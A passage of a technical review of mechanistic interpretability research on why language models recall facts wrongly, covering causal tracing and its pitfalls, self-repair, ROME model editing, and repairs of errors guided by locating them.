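| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

As the diagnosis predicts, the translation vector helped on prompts where the model had the right English answer. It raised the share of correct final answers on these prompts from 39.6% to 67.7%, averaged over the five non-English languages. The recall vector is harder to interpret because it also raised accuracy in English by 11 points. It may work partly by making the model give a short factual answer, as worked examples do in any language.

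An ablation experiment links the recall failures to particular components. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues disabled the five attention heads that mattered most for each relation in English. In other languages, this disrupted correct answers but had little effect on wrong ones, which suggests that the model wasn't using those heads when it failed. After they added the recall vector, disabling the heads mattered again. Since the heads help select the answer, this suggests that recall fails at the extraction stage.

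Other recall failures probably begin with enrichment. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely give consistent answers across languages when they fail to match an entity's names in those languages, and that adding the subject's English name to the prompt substantially improved recall. A Japanese spelling of "Space Needle" may not activate what the model learned under the English name. The 78.3% can't be divided between the two causes, because Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the answer at the last prompt token and did not study enrichment at the subject.

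Translation failures fit the two-stage account less well. If "Buddhism" ranks first at the last token but the model fails to produce the Japanese word, the model has already enriched the subject and extracted the right attribute. In Llama-3.2-3B, the failure seems to occur at a third step, a conversion that English questions don't need. In XGLM and EuroLLM, information about the output language arrives before extraction, so the same wrong answer could be an extraction failure. Nobody has run both sets of experiments on one model, so the difference could come from the models or from the methods.

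## How far can a causal trace be trusted?

A patching result may not describe ordinary recall, because the apparent location of a recall failure can change with how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and scores the answer, how well the model compensates for damage, and which prompts go into the average.

### Noise against swapped subjects

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had found a peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token. They used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). They corrupted each prompt once by adding noise to the subject and once by swapping in the other subject in the pair. Then they restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time.

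The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak no longer stood out with swapped subjects, whether the answer was scored by probability or by logit difference. Across several window sizes, the highest effect was two to five times larger with noise than with swapped subjects.

The noise may exaggerate the peak, but the two experiments also measure slightly different things. Noise on "Eiffel Tower" hides both the landmark's location and the fact that it is a landmark, so restoring the MLP outputs can bring back both. Swapping in "Kinkakuji Temple" still gives the model a landmark, but it also introduces a strong competing answer, "Kyoto", which the restored outputs have to overcome.

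Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. When Zhang and Nanda traced simple arithmetic in GPT-J, swapping the numbers produced peaks up to four times as concentrated as those from noise for addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. A researcher therefore can't correct a noise-based trace by dividing it by a fixed factor.

### Does noise put the model into unnatural states?

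Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to hide, because the model was never trained on noised vectors. Their evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". At the last token, heads called name movers attend to the right name and copy it.

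On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads then showed the same pattern with the names reversed. When noise corrupted the second "John" instead, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).

This division may be normal, because the noise hides which name occurs twice, and even a model that worked perfectly would then have trouble choosing. Zhang and Nanda got better evidence by restoring the outputs of the heads that direct the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49), so the noise had apparently damaged something else that the name movers depend on.

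Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they didn't test for unnatural states in factual recall. They also don't claim that the results from noise are illusory or overly inflated.

The concern is greater for the error traces by Yu, Cao and colleagues, who used much stronger noise than Meng and colleagues. If the noise also disrupts the later heads that read the subject, restoring a single state at the subject may fail to bring the wrong answer back, while restoring a late state at the last prompt token bypasses those heads and succeeds. The noise would then make the error look like a late-site error. Researchers could check this by replacing Toulouse with another city for which the model gives a different answer, tracing the error again and seeing whether it stays in the same group.

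Some of the two-site pattern may appear with almost any corrupted input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models sometimes answer correctly despite corrupted text. They trained small transformers without MLPs on arithmetic sequences, corrupted some of the numbers and restored clean states. In the first layer of their 10-layer model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from restoring the final position. They saw a similar shift in pretrained language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

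These sequences have no subject whose attributes the model could look up. A shift from the corrupted tokens to the last token is therefore not enough to identify enrichment and extraction. It may only show the route from the damaged input to the output. This weakens the argument that finding the same two sites in wrong answers confirms that they failed. The middle-layer MLP peak is more specific to recall, but it is also the part that changed most when Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects.

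### The score and the window

The score affects which of the subject's tokens appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token, again five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
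| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In GPT-2 XL, the middle subject tokens had a larger total effect than the last one when noise was combined with a logit difference. Yu, Cao and colleagues used the same combination in their June revision but patched MLPs only at the last subject token. If their models behaved like GPT-2 XL, this patching may have missed a good part of what the MLPs do with the subject. A small measured contribution from the MLPs would then be weak evidence of an enrichment failure. Patching all the subject's tokens and reporting both scores would show how much the diagnosis depends on these choices.

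Restoring several layers together also makes the peak more pronounced. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time, they found only a weak peak at layer 15. They then compared the effect of restoring a whole window of layers with the sum of the single-layer effects in that window. With noise corruption and the probability metric, which Meng and colleagues had used, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 for ten.

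A windowed trace can't attribute an error to a single layer, because it restores several layers together. If single-layer effects are too small to measure, gradually widening the window will at least show how many layers must be restored for a measurable effect.

### When later layers compensate for damage

Experiments that damage a component have a different problem, because later parts of the model may respond to the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts from CounterFact. The researchers measured the importance of each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the last prompt token in two ways. They used embedding-space projection to calculate the direct effect, which is how much an output itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. They also replaced each output with one from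 another prompt and measured how much that logit dropped.

For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since the replacement removes the module's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues projected the outputs of the later layers before and after the damage. In one example, when they replaced the attention output at layer 18, the attention module at layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs also normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the attention module that promoted the answer was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, only part of which came from backup attention.

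Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair for individual attention heads across several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

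Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream's vector. The normalisation divides by the vector's length, so all the remaining contributions to the logits grow, even if no other component changes its behaviour.

Self-repair makes it harder to conclude that a component played no part in an error just because disabling it changed little. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion about the role of the English recall heads in Llama's wrong answers in other languages. Those heads may have contributed to the errors, with later layers compensating when the heads were disabled. Disabling them did damage correct answers, which makes this less likely, but self-repair varies too much between prompts to rule it out.

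Projection can check a causal result. If a head's output at the last prompt token adds little to the wrong answer's logit, and disabling the head also changes that logit little, the head probably didn't promote that answer directly. If the output adds a lot but disabling the head changes the logit little, the rest of the model has probably compensated.

### Several paths to the same fact

McGrath and colleagues studied compensation at the last prompt token. Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy at the subject, where enrichment takes place. For each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly with a single token. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should lead to "German". Their method finds a small set of layers that is enough to process the subject:

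1. Lock the subject's state. The experimenter copies the state of "Angela Merkel" after one layer into all higher layers, so the subject receives no further processing. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" sets an upper limit for the search.
2. Isolate a subset of layers. Only the chosen layers process Merkel's name, each taking the output of the previous chosen layer as its input. The skipped layers hold states from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", so any later token that attends to the subject there gets information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel.
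3. Build the path greedily. Starting from the embeddings, the search jumps as far ahead as it can without losing the answer, adds the layer it reaches and continues from there. In the Merkel example, a jump to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German". The next jump reaches layer 8.

Locking showed that the subject needed no processing after layer 4.61 on average in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, though some facts needed it until layer 15 or even 20. The minimal paths averaged 5.91 layers in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embeddings as a layer. Hochman and colleagues describe the paths as non-contiguous, but only 33.1% of them skip at least one layer in LLaMA, compared with 78.6% in Qwen.

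A skipped layer may still help in an ordinary run, because the search counts a layer as unnecessary if "German" remains the top prediction, even if its probability falls a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures like this can hide components that each contribute a little.

The final state on the path was often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all the higher layers but put the other subject's states in the lower ones, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In these cases, later tokens evidently also need information from the subject at earlier layers. A researcher who finds too little information in one subject state can't conclude that enrichment failed, because the model may draw on several layers. To test this, the researcher would have to patch the subject's states at all those layers together.

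Hochman and colleagues then removed the upper limit and let the search continue into higher layers. This produced a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
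| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path also worked with the end of the other. A greedy search doesn't try every combination, so there are probably more paths than it found.

The states from the other subject might have shaped these results, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without them, filling the skipped layers with the most recent state from the path instead. The paths were nearly the same length as before, but the alternatives ended about three to four layers later. The number of layers needed therefore seems fairly robust, while the depth at which the alternatives end depends partly on the intervention.

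It is unclear whether the model ever uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues suggest the paths may be remnants of training. The experiments show only that the model can recall a fact through them when someone reroutes the computation.

Even so, the alternatives make it harder to blame an error on one layer. If the early MLPs contribute unusually little to "Seattle" when the model gives the wrong city, that doesn't fully explain the error unless the later layers also fail to supply "Seattle". Similarly, if later layers can often recall the second fact in a two-step question too, identifying the bridge entity late may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

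Researchers could run the path search on prompts the model answers wrongly and look for a subset of layers that produces the right answer. Finding "Seattle" this way would suggest that the model had stored the fact but didn't retrieve it in the ordinary run. The search tries many combinations and could produce "Seattle" by chance, so it would need a control that counts how often other cities appear.

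To test more directly whether a proposed set of components is responsible for an error, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting everything outside the set and checking whether the error remains. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the set is enough to produce it. If the model also gives the wrong answer when the experimenter corrupts only the set, it has another way of making the same mistake.

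### Recall mixed with guesswork

Averaging over many prompts assumes that the model handles them in roughly the same way. Saynova and colleagues tested this assumption by tracing different kinds of answers separately in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. For exact recall, they used correct answers about well-known subjects, keeping only those that reached the model's top three predictions under at least five wordings of the prompt and didn't match a known shortcut. For heuristics, they invented subjects, which the model can't have learned about, and kept predictions that were stable across wordings. For guesses, they used obscure subjects and kept predictions that reached the top three under only one wording.

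The three kinds of answers had different traces in GPT-2 XL:

| | Example | Where restoring states matters most | Largest drop when the last token can't attend to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore | Middle MLPs at the last subject token | About 80% |
| Heuristic | Hirashima Hideyoshi has a citizenship of Japan | No position stands out | Little or none |
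| Guess | Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia (the right answer is Berlin) | Late layers at the last prompt token | About 40% |

Saynova and colleagues then traced 1,000 prompts split almost evenly among the three groups. The average over all of them showed the familiar peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token, although 67% of the prompts came from groups that don't clearly show it. An average over a mixed dataset can therefore look like evidence about recall in general when only a third of the prompts involve recall.

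The result for heuristics is puzzling when the model relies on the subject's name. The model presumably answers "Japan" because the name sounds Japanese, so the answer should depend on the subject. Yet blocking attention to the subject only slightly lowered the probability of such answers. The information may have passed through a route that the knockout did not block, so a small drop does not rule out an error based on the subject's name.

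The model's confidence explains some of the difference between the groups. The main traces used each group's most probable predictions. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability predictions instead, the last prompt token mattered more. Strong effects at that token could therefore reflect low confidence, the way the model produced the answer, or both.

These findings weaken the March estimate that Yu, Cao and colleagues made of late-site errors, because we expect a guess to meet their rule for that label. If the model knows nothing about a company and names a likely country, the error could count under the rule as a failure to select the right item, even though the model had nothing to select from.

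One way to detect such a mixture is to normalise each prompt's effect before averaging:

normalised IE = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / |P(clean) − P(corrupted)|

Suppose corruption lowers the probability of one answer from 80% to 10%, and restoring a state raises it to 45%. For another answer, corruption lowers the probability from 6% to 2%, and restoring the state has no effect. The ordinary indirect effects are 35 points and 0, which average 17.5 points. Dividing each effect by the probability lost to corruption gives normalised effects of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The ordinary average is large because the first answer had much more probability to lose, whereas the normalised average weights both prompts equally. When Saynova and colleagues normalised the effects in their mixed sample, the peak at the last subject token weakened. A large difference between the two averages suggests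 that the dataset mixes different processes.

Normalising is less useful when the corruption barely affects the answer, because the denominator is close to zero. Among the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, noise on the subject raised the probability of the answer in 22 cases and lowered it by less than 40% in another 37. Some of these prompts lead to the same answer whoever the subject is. For example, "professionally plays the sport of ice" leads to "hockey". Eight prompts in the collection contain the word "not", so the answer counted as correct makes the sentence false.

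It is better to separate the errors by likely cause before tracing them. Researchers can ask each question in several wordings and set aside the wrong answers that change, since these are probably guesses. They can also replace the subject with "he" or "it" and set aside the wrong answers that stay the same, since these probably come from the rest of the prompt. Only the remaining errors are good candidates for a failure to recall a particular fact.

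The traces may help with this sorting. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish exact recall, heuristics, guesses and ordinary text using the indirect effects at three token positions. It was right 73–78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. But GPT-2 XL's 1,322 recall prompts cover only 191 facts, so the network may have been tested on new wordings of facts it had seen in training. The groups also differ in how well known their subjects are, and the network could have learned to detect that difference rather than how the model produced its answer.

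## Does locating a failure help to detect or repair it?

Saynova and colleagues' classifier used indirect effects to identify how a model had produced an answer. In the March version of their study, Yu and colleagues used similar measurements to predict whether an answer was wrong.

Predicting an error from a location requires less than repairing it there, because activity at the location can predict the error without causing it. Changing the location can also correct the error even if nothing was wrong there, and a change that works at one location might work better at another.

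### Predicting errors from causal effects

To build a detector, Yu and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-2 XL's internal units affected the log probability of the answer being judged. They couldn't use the log ratio between the wrong object and the true one, because a detector has to work without knowing the right answer. Patching the units one by one would have been too slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each unit. They then trained a logistic regression to classify answers as right or wrong from 4,800 estimated effects per question.

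The detector was tested on ParaRel, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Accuracy (%) | ParaRel | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 62.1 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Gradient times activation | 68.9 | 68.3 | 60.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 69.9 | 67.4 | 53.2 |
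| Estimated causal effects | 70.7 | 69.8 | 60.8 |

The causal effects did best on all three datasets, but they beat the strongest alternative by only 0.8, 1.5 and 0.7 points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a lead of 0.7 points is about six questions. Yu and colleagues attribute the better results to interventions. They approximate each unit's causal effect by multiplying its gradient by the change in its activation between two runs. However, multiplying the gradient by the activation itself, which needs only one run, worked almost as well.

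The ParaRel figure may also be too high. Unless the cross-validation kept all wordings of a fact in the same fold, the detector's training data could have included paraphrases of test questions.

The detector uses effects from all 48 layers, so its accuracy doesn't show that the two sites from the causal traces are especially informative. Yu and colleagues could have tested this by training one detector on those sites and another on the same number of units elsewhere. It is also unclear which errors the detector catches. Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on a real association with the subject are much harder to tell from correct answers than other errors are.

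### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their theory of storage with rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes an MLP's second matrix so that it returns a new value for the subject's key. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The experimenter runs the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and averages the MLP's internal activations at the last subject token. The average is the key k*.
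2. Find the value. An optimiser searches for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change the matrix W so that it returns v* for k*:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Λ is the scaled difference between the new value and the old one. C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it reduces the edit's effect on those keys. The edit changes the MLP's output for another subject in proportion to the dot product of that subject's key with C⁻¹k*. If that dot product is a tenth as large as the one for k*, the output changes by a tenth as much.

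After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the true one on 96.4% of reworded prompts. The true object was more probable on 75.4% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on the reworded prompts but only 40.4% on those about neighbouring subjects.

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the MLP peak in the causal traces. They took this to confirm that the traces showed where the model stores facts. But they compared averages over many facts, and those averages can agree even if a fact's own trace doesn't predict where to edit it.

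### Does a fact's trace show where to edit it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring the MLP outputs of five layers at a time. For many facts, the largest effect lay outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit this model. They then used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false object's probability that it achieved.

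Tracing effects were a poor guide to which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably explains so much of that variation because scores were lower at the last layer than at the others.

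Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, some of which resemble causal tracing more closely. They illustrate them with the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain:

| Task | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Makes "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Makes the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Makes "Spain" less probable |
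| Fact amplification | Makes "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Makes "Spain" more probable while noise hides the subject |

They ran these tasks with ROME, with a variant that spreads the edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, which left far more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment. Yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most, about 3 points, in fact forcing with fine-tuning, and at most 1.5 in the other tasks. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and has little practical use. Tracing was almost no help in fact amplification, the task closest to repairing a weak memory.

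All these experiments used facts that the model already recalled. When the model answers incorrectly, there is no correct run to trace, so the trace is likely to be an even poorer guide.

### Why tracing and editing disagree

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. The redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found at the subject fit this suggestion. But Hase and colleagues also point out a difficulty, since earlier research had found that swapping layers badly damages a model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. (Meng and colleagues relied on a study that found the opposite.)

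They also argue that tracing finds where a run carries information about the fact, which is not necessarily where new information can override the old. A late layer might carry the fact clearly but leave too few layers after it for an edit to take effect.

The location may also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing and editing facts, reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. For the Space Needle, the location moved from layer 18 to layer 14 when "The Space Needle is located in downtown" became "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". These are only a few examples, but an edit is supposed to work for every wording, so a location that depends on the wording is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

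Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, offer the simpler explanation that most facts have nearly the same best layer for editing. They edited each fact at every layer, then compared the best result for each fact with the result from using a single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the fixed layer achieved 98.7% of the requested rewrites in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B and 100% in Gemma3-12B, while choosing the best layer for each fact achieved 100% in all three. If one layer suits nearly every fact, tracing facts individually can do little to improve the edits.

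Tracing can still help to choose that one layer. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, a layer chosen by average tracing effects worked better than a random one. A gradient-based method, which picks the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers are most similar, usually did better still. On biographies in GPT-2 XL, 74.8% of the rewrites succeeded at the layer it chose, compared with 68.9% at the traced layer and 82.6% at the best fixed layer. On CounterFact, the gap between the two methods was smaller, 95.9% against 94.2%.

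Park and Jo found something similar in diffusion models. Edits worked best at the last subject token, as tracing suggested, but the best layers only partly matched the traced ones, so they chose the layers by trial and error. Tracing seems to be better at identifying which token to edit than which layer.

A whole layer may also be too coarse a target. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that locates individual neurons. The method edited facts more successfully than methods based on causal tracing and did less damage to unrelated facts, though the edited models wrote somewhat less fluently. But the methods also differ in how they change the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the more precise location helped.

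Finally, training can move the mechanism that a researcher has located. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that the circuits for skills that depend on attention change drastically during training. A location measured beforehand may be out of date before training ends. This is less of a concern for ROME, which makes a single small change to an MLP, than for repairs that need many training steps.

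### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this assumption with truthfulness instead of individual facts. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

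Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads helped much less. This difference is weaker evidence for the location than it seems, because when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both sets nearly matched training across all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were as effective on their own, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

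The same problem affects repairs of factual recall. ROME searches for any vector that makes the model give the requested answer. If a model answers "Washington" because extraction failed, ROME could correct the answer by making "Seattle" overwhelmingly prominent at "le", even though enrichment had worked. A successful repair would therefore not show which stage had failed.

To test whether a method finds the right location, researchers need to know where the information is stored. They can't use another localisation method to check, because agreement between the two wouldn't show that either was right. *LACUNA* (2026) provides models in which researchers fixed where the data would be stored before training on it. It is meant for unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular information.

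Even a correct location may not be the best place to intervene. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled unlearning experiment in which the researchers could accurately identify the location they had set up, but knowing it didn't predict which intervention would work better. In further comparisons, the best set of parameters to change depended on the training objective and the kind of information.

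### Training the two stages

In June 2024, Yu and colleagues used their account of enrichment and extraction failures to design a repair. They fine-tuned models on questions they had answered wrongly, with a loss that also depends on the projections of internal outputs. For a true answer y and the model's wrong answer y′, it is

L = L_NLL + λ · L_MHM

L_MHM = −Σ log p_m(y) − Σ log [p_a(y) / p_a(y′)]

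L_NLL is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. p_m and p_a are the probabilities from projecting an MLP's output and an attention module's output onto the vocabulary, and each sum runs over a chosen set of layers. Yu and colleagues set λ to 1. The MLP term encourages a higher probability for the true answer, and the attention term encourages a higher probability for the true answer relative to the wrong one. If an attention output gives the true answer, "Seattle", 1% and the wrong answer, "Washington", 4%, it adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the loss, and it adds nothing once the two probabilities are equal.

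Yu and colleagues tested the repaired models on GPT-4's paraphrases of the training questions. They also measured how many of the original model's correct answers stayed correct after the repair.

| Errors repaired / correct answers kept (%) | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8 / 82.3 | 44.1 / 96.5 |
| Llama-2, with the added loss | 47.6 / 95.5 | 48.2 / 95.6 |
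| Pythia, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.9 / 89.9 | 34.7 / 96.7 |
| Pythia, with the added loss | 46.9 / 92.4 | 45.9 / 93.5 |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.4 / 86.0 | 46.0 / 92.3 |
| GPT-J, with the added loss | 43.8 / 89.4 | 49.7 / 95.8 |

The added loss repaired more errors in all six comparisons, usually without losing more correct answers. However, the model had been trained on every tested question in another wording, along with its answer, so the results don't show that it got better at recalling facts in general. More than half of the errors remained even after eight passes through the training questions.

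The results also don't show that the diagnosis was useful. Yu and colleagues had traced enrichment failures to lower-layer MLPs, but they applied both terms at layers 20 to 25, which are in the upper half of all three models. They chose these layers because the projections there contained the most information about the true answer. Training can still change the lower layers, since their outputs feed into the higher ones, but the loss doesn't target them. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with other layers and don't test either term alone. A similar loss at layers 5 to 10 might have worked as well or better.

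They also trained on every error with the same loss, whether it was an enrichment or extraction failure. To test the diagnosis, they could have used only the MLP term for enrichment failures and only the attention term for extraction failures, then swapped the two. If the matched terms repaired more errors than the swapped ones, the diagnosis would have helped to choose a repair.

Yu and colleagues see some support for the distinction in the results of other methods. In Pythia, a knowledge-editing method called MEND repaired 34.3% of errors on Natural Questions but only 25.4% on TruthfulQA. DoLa, which contrasts the projections of later and earlier layers as the model answers, repaired 23.8% on Natural Questions and 46.6% on TruthfulQA. They suggest that editing helps when the model lacks knowledge and DoLa helps when it has to reject a tempting wrong answer. But the difference could also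 arise because the model had to write its own answers to Natural Questions and only had to rank given answers on TruthfulQA.

### Recent repairs guided by location

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, located errors by searching for parts of the MLPs that a model does better without. They gave every row of the MLP matrices a switch and trained the switches, with the weights frozen, so that turning some rows off would correct the model's errors without affecting its correct answers. They then trained only those rows, about 1.5% of the total, on corrected answers. Most of their tests used school mathematics problems:

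| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 73 |
| LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method | 88 | 50 |
| Training only the located rows | 91 | 77 |

The repair beat LoRA in both models, but LoRA's collapse in Llama suggests LoRA was a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues also tested their repair on medical exam questions, which depend more on factual recall. It corrected 78.5% of the selected errors in Qwen and 81.0% in Llama, against about 65% for LoRA. But most of those questions were in the training data. On the full medical benchmark, Qwen improved from 59% to 60% and Llama stayed at 59%, so the repair mostly fixed errors that were used to train it.

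On four sets of mathematics problems, switching off the located rows raised accuracy to 90–95%, while switching off the same number of random rows left it at 13.5% or less on average. This supports the claim that the located rows contribute to the errors. But Liu and colleagues didn't train the random rows, and Wang and Veitch found with attention heads that training can produce an effective change where a simple intervention fails. The located rows may therefore be a good place to make the repair, but not the best one.

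Other recent repairs have had smaller effects. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied agents that try to use web page elements that don't exist. Intervening on the ten attention heads and three MLPs most closely linked to these errors fixed 4.4% of them and broke 3.5% of the valid outputs. An intervention at layers 22 to 24 did better, fixing 8.9% and breaking 2.4%, even though most of the components it changed had shown little effect individually.

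*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examined reasoning errors that appear when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. It predicted that errors concentrated in a few layers would be easier to repair than errors spread through the network. Llama-3 had the most concentrated errors, and fine-tuning its layers 3 to 5 fixed 11.3% of them. Editing Qwen with ROME made it slightly worse. Adding correction vectors fixed 12.2% of errors in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. This order fits the prediction, but the three models differ in many other ways.

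*TRACE* (2026) comes closest to choosing a repair by diagnosis, selecting a correction according to how support for the possible answers changes from layer to layer. In one example, the true answer leads through almost the whole network and falls behind only in the final layers. In another, "Vestfold" is strongest in the earliest layers, but later layers gradually replace it with "Oslo". Taking the answer from the layers just before the end would correct the first error but not the second, so *TRACE* argues that no fixed correction can suit both.

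None of these repairs was tested by sorting recall errors into enrichment and extraction failures and comparing a repair that matches the failure with one that doesn't. In the closest result, from work on other languages, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues found that a vector that promotes translation helped when the model already had the right answer in English. An equivalent test for English questions would also need to apply the same repairs at random locations, with the same amount of training, and use facts the model hadn't seen during the repair.
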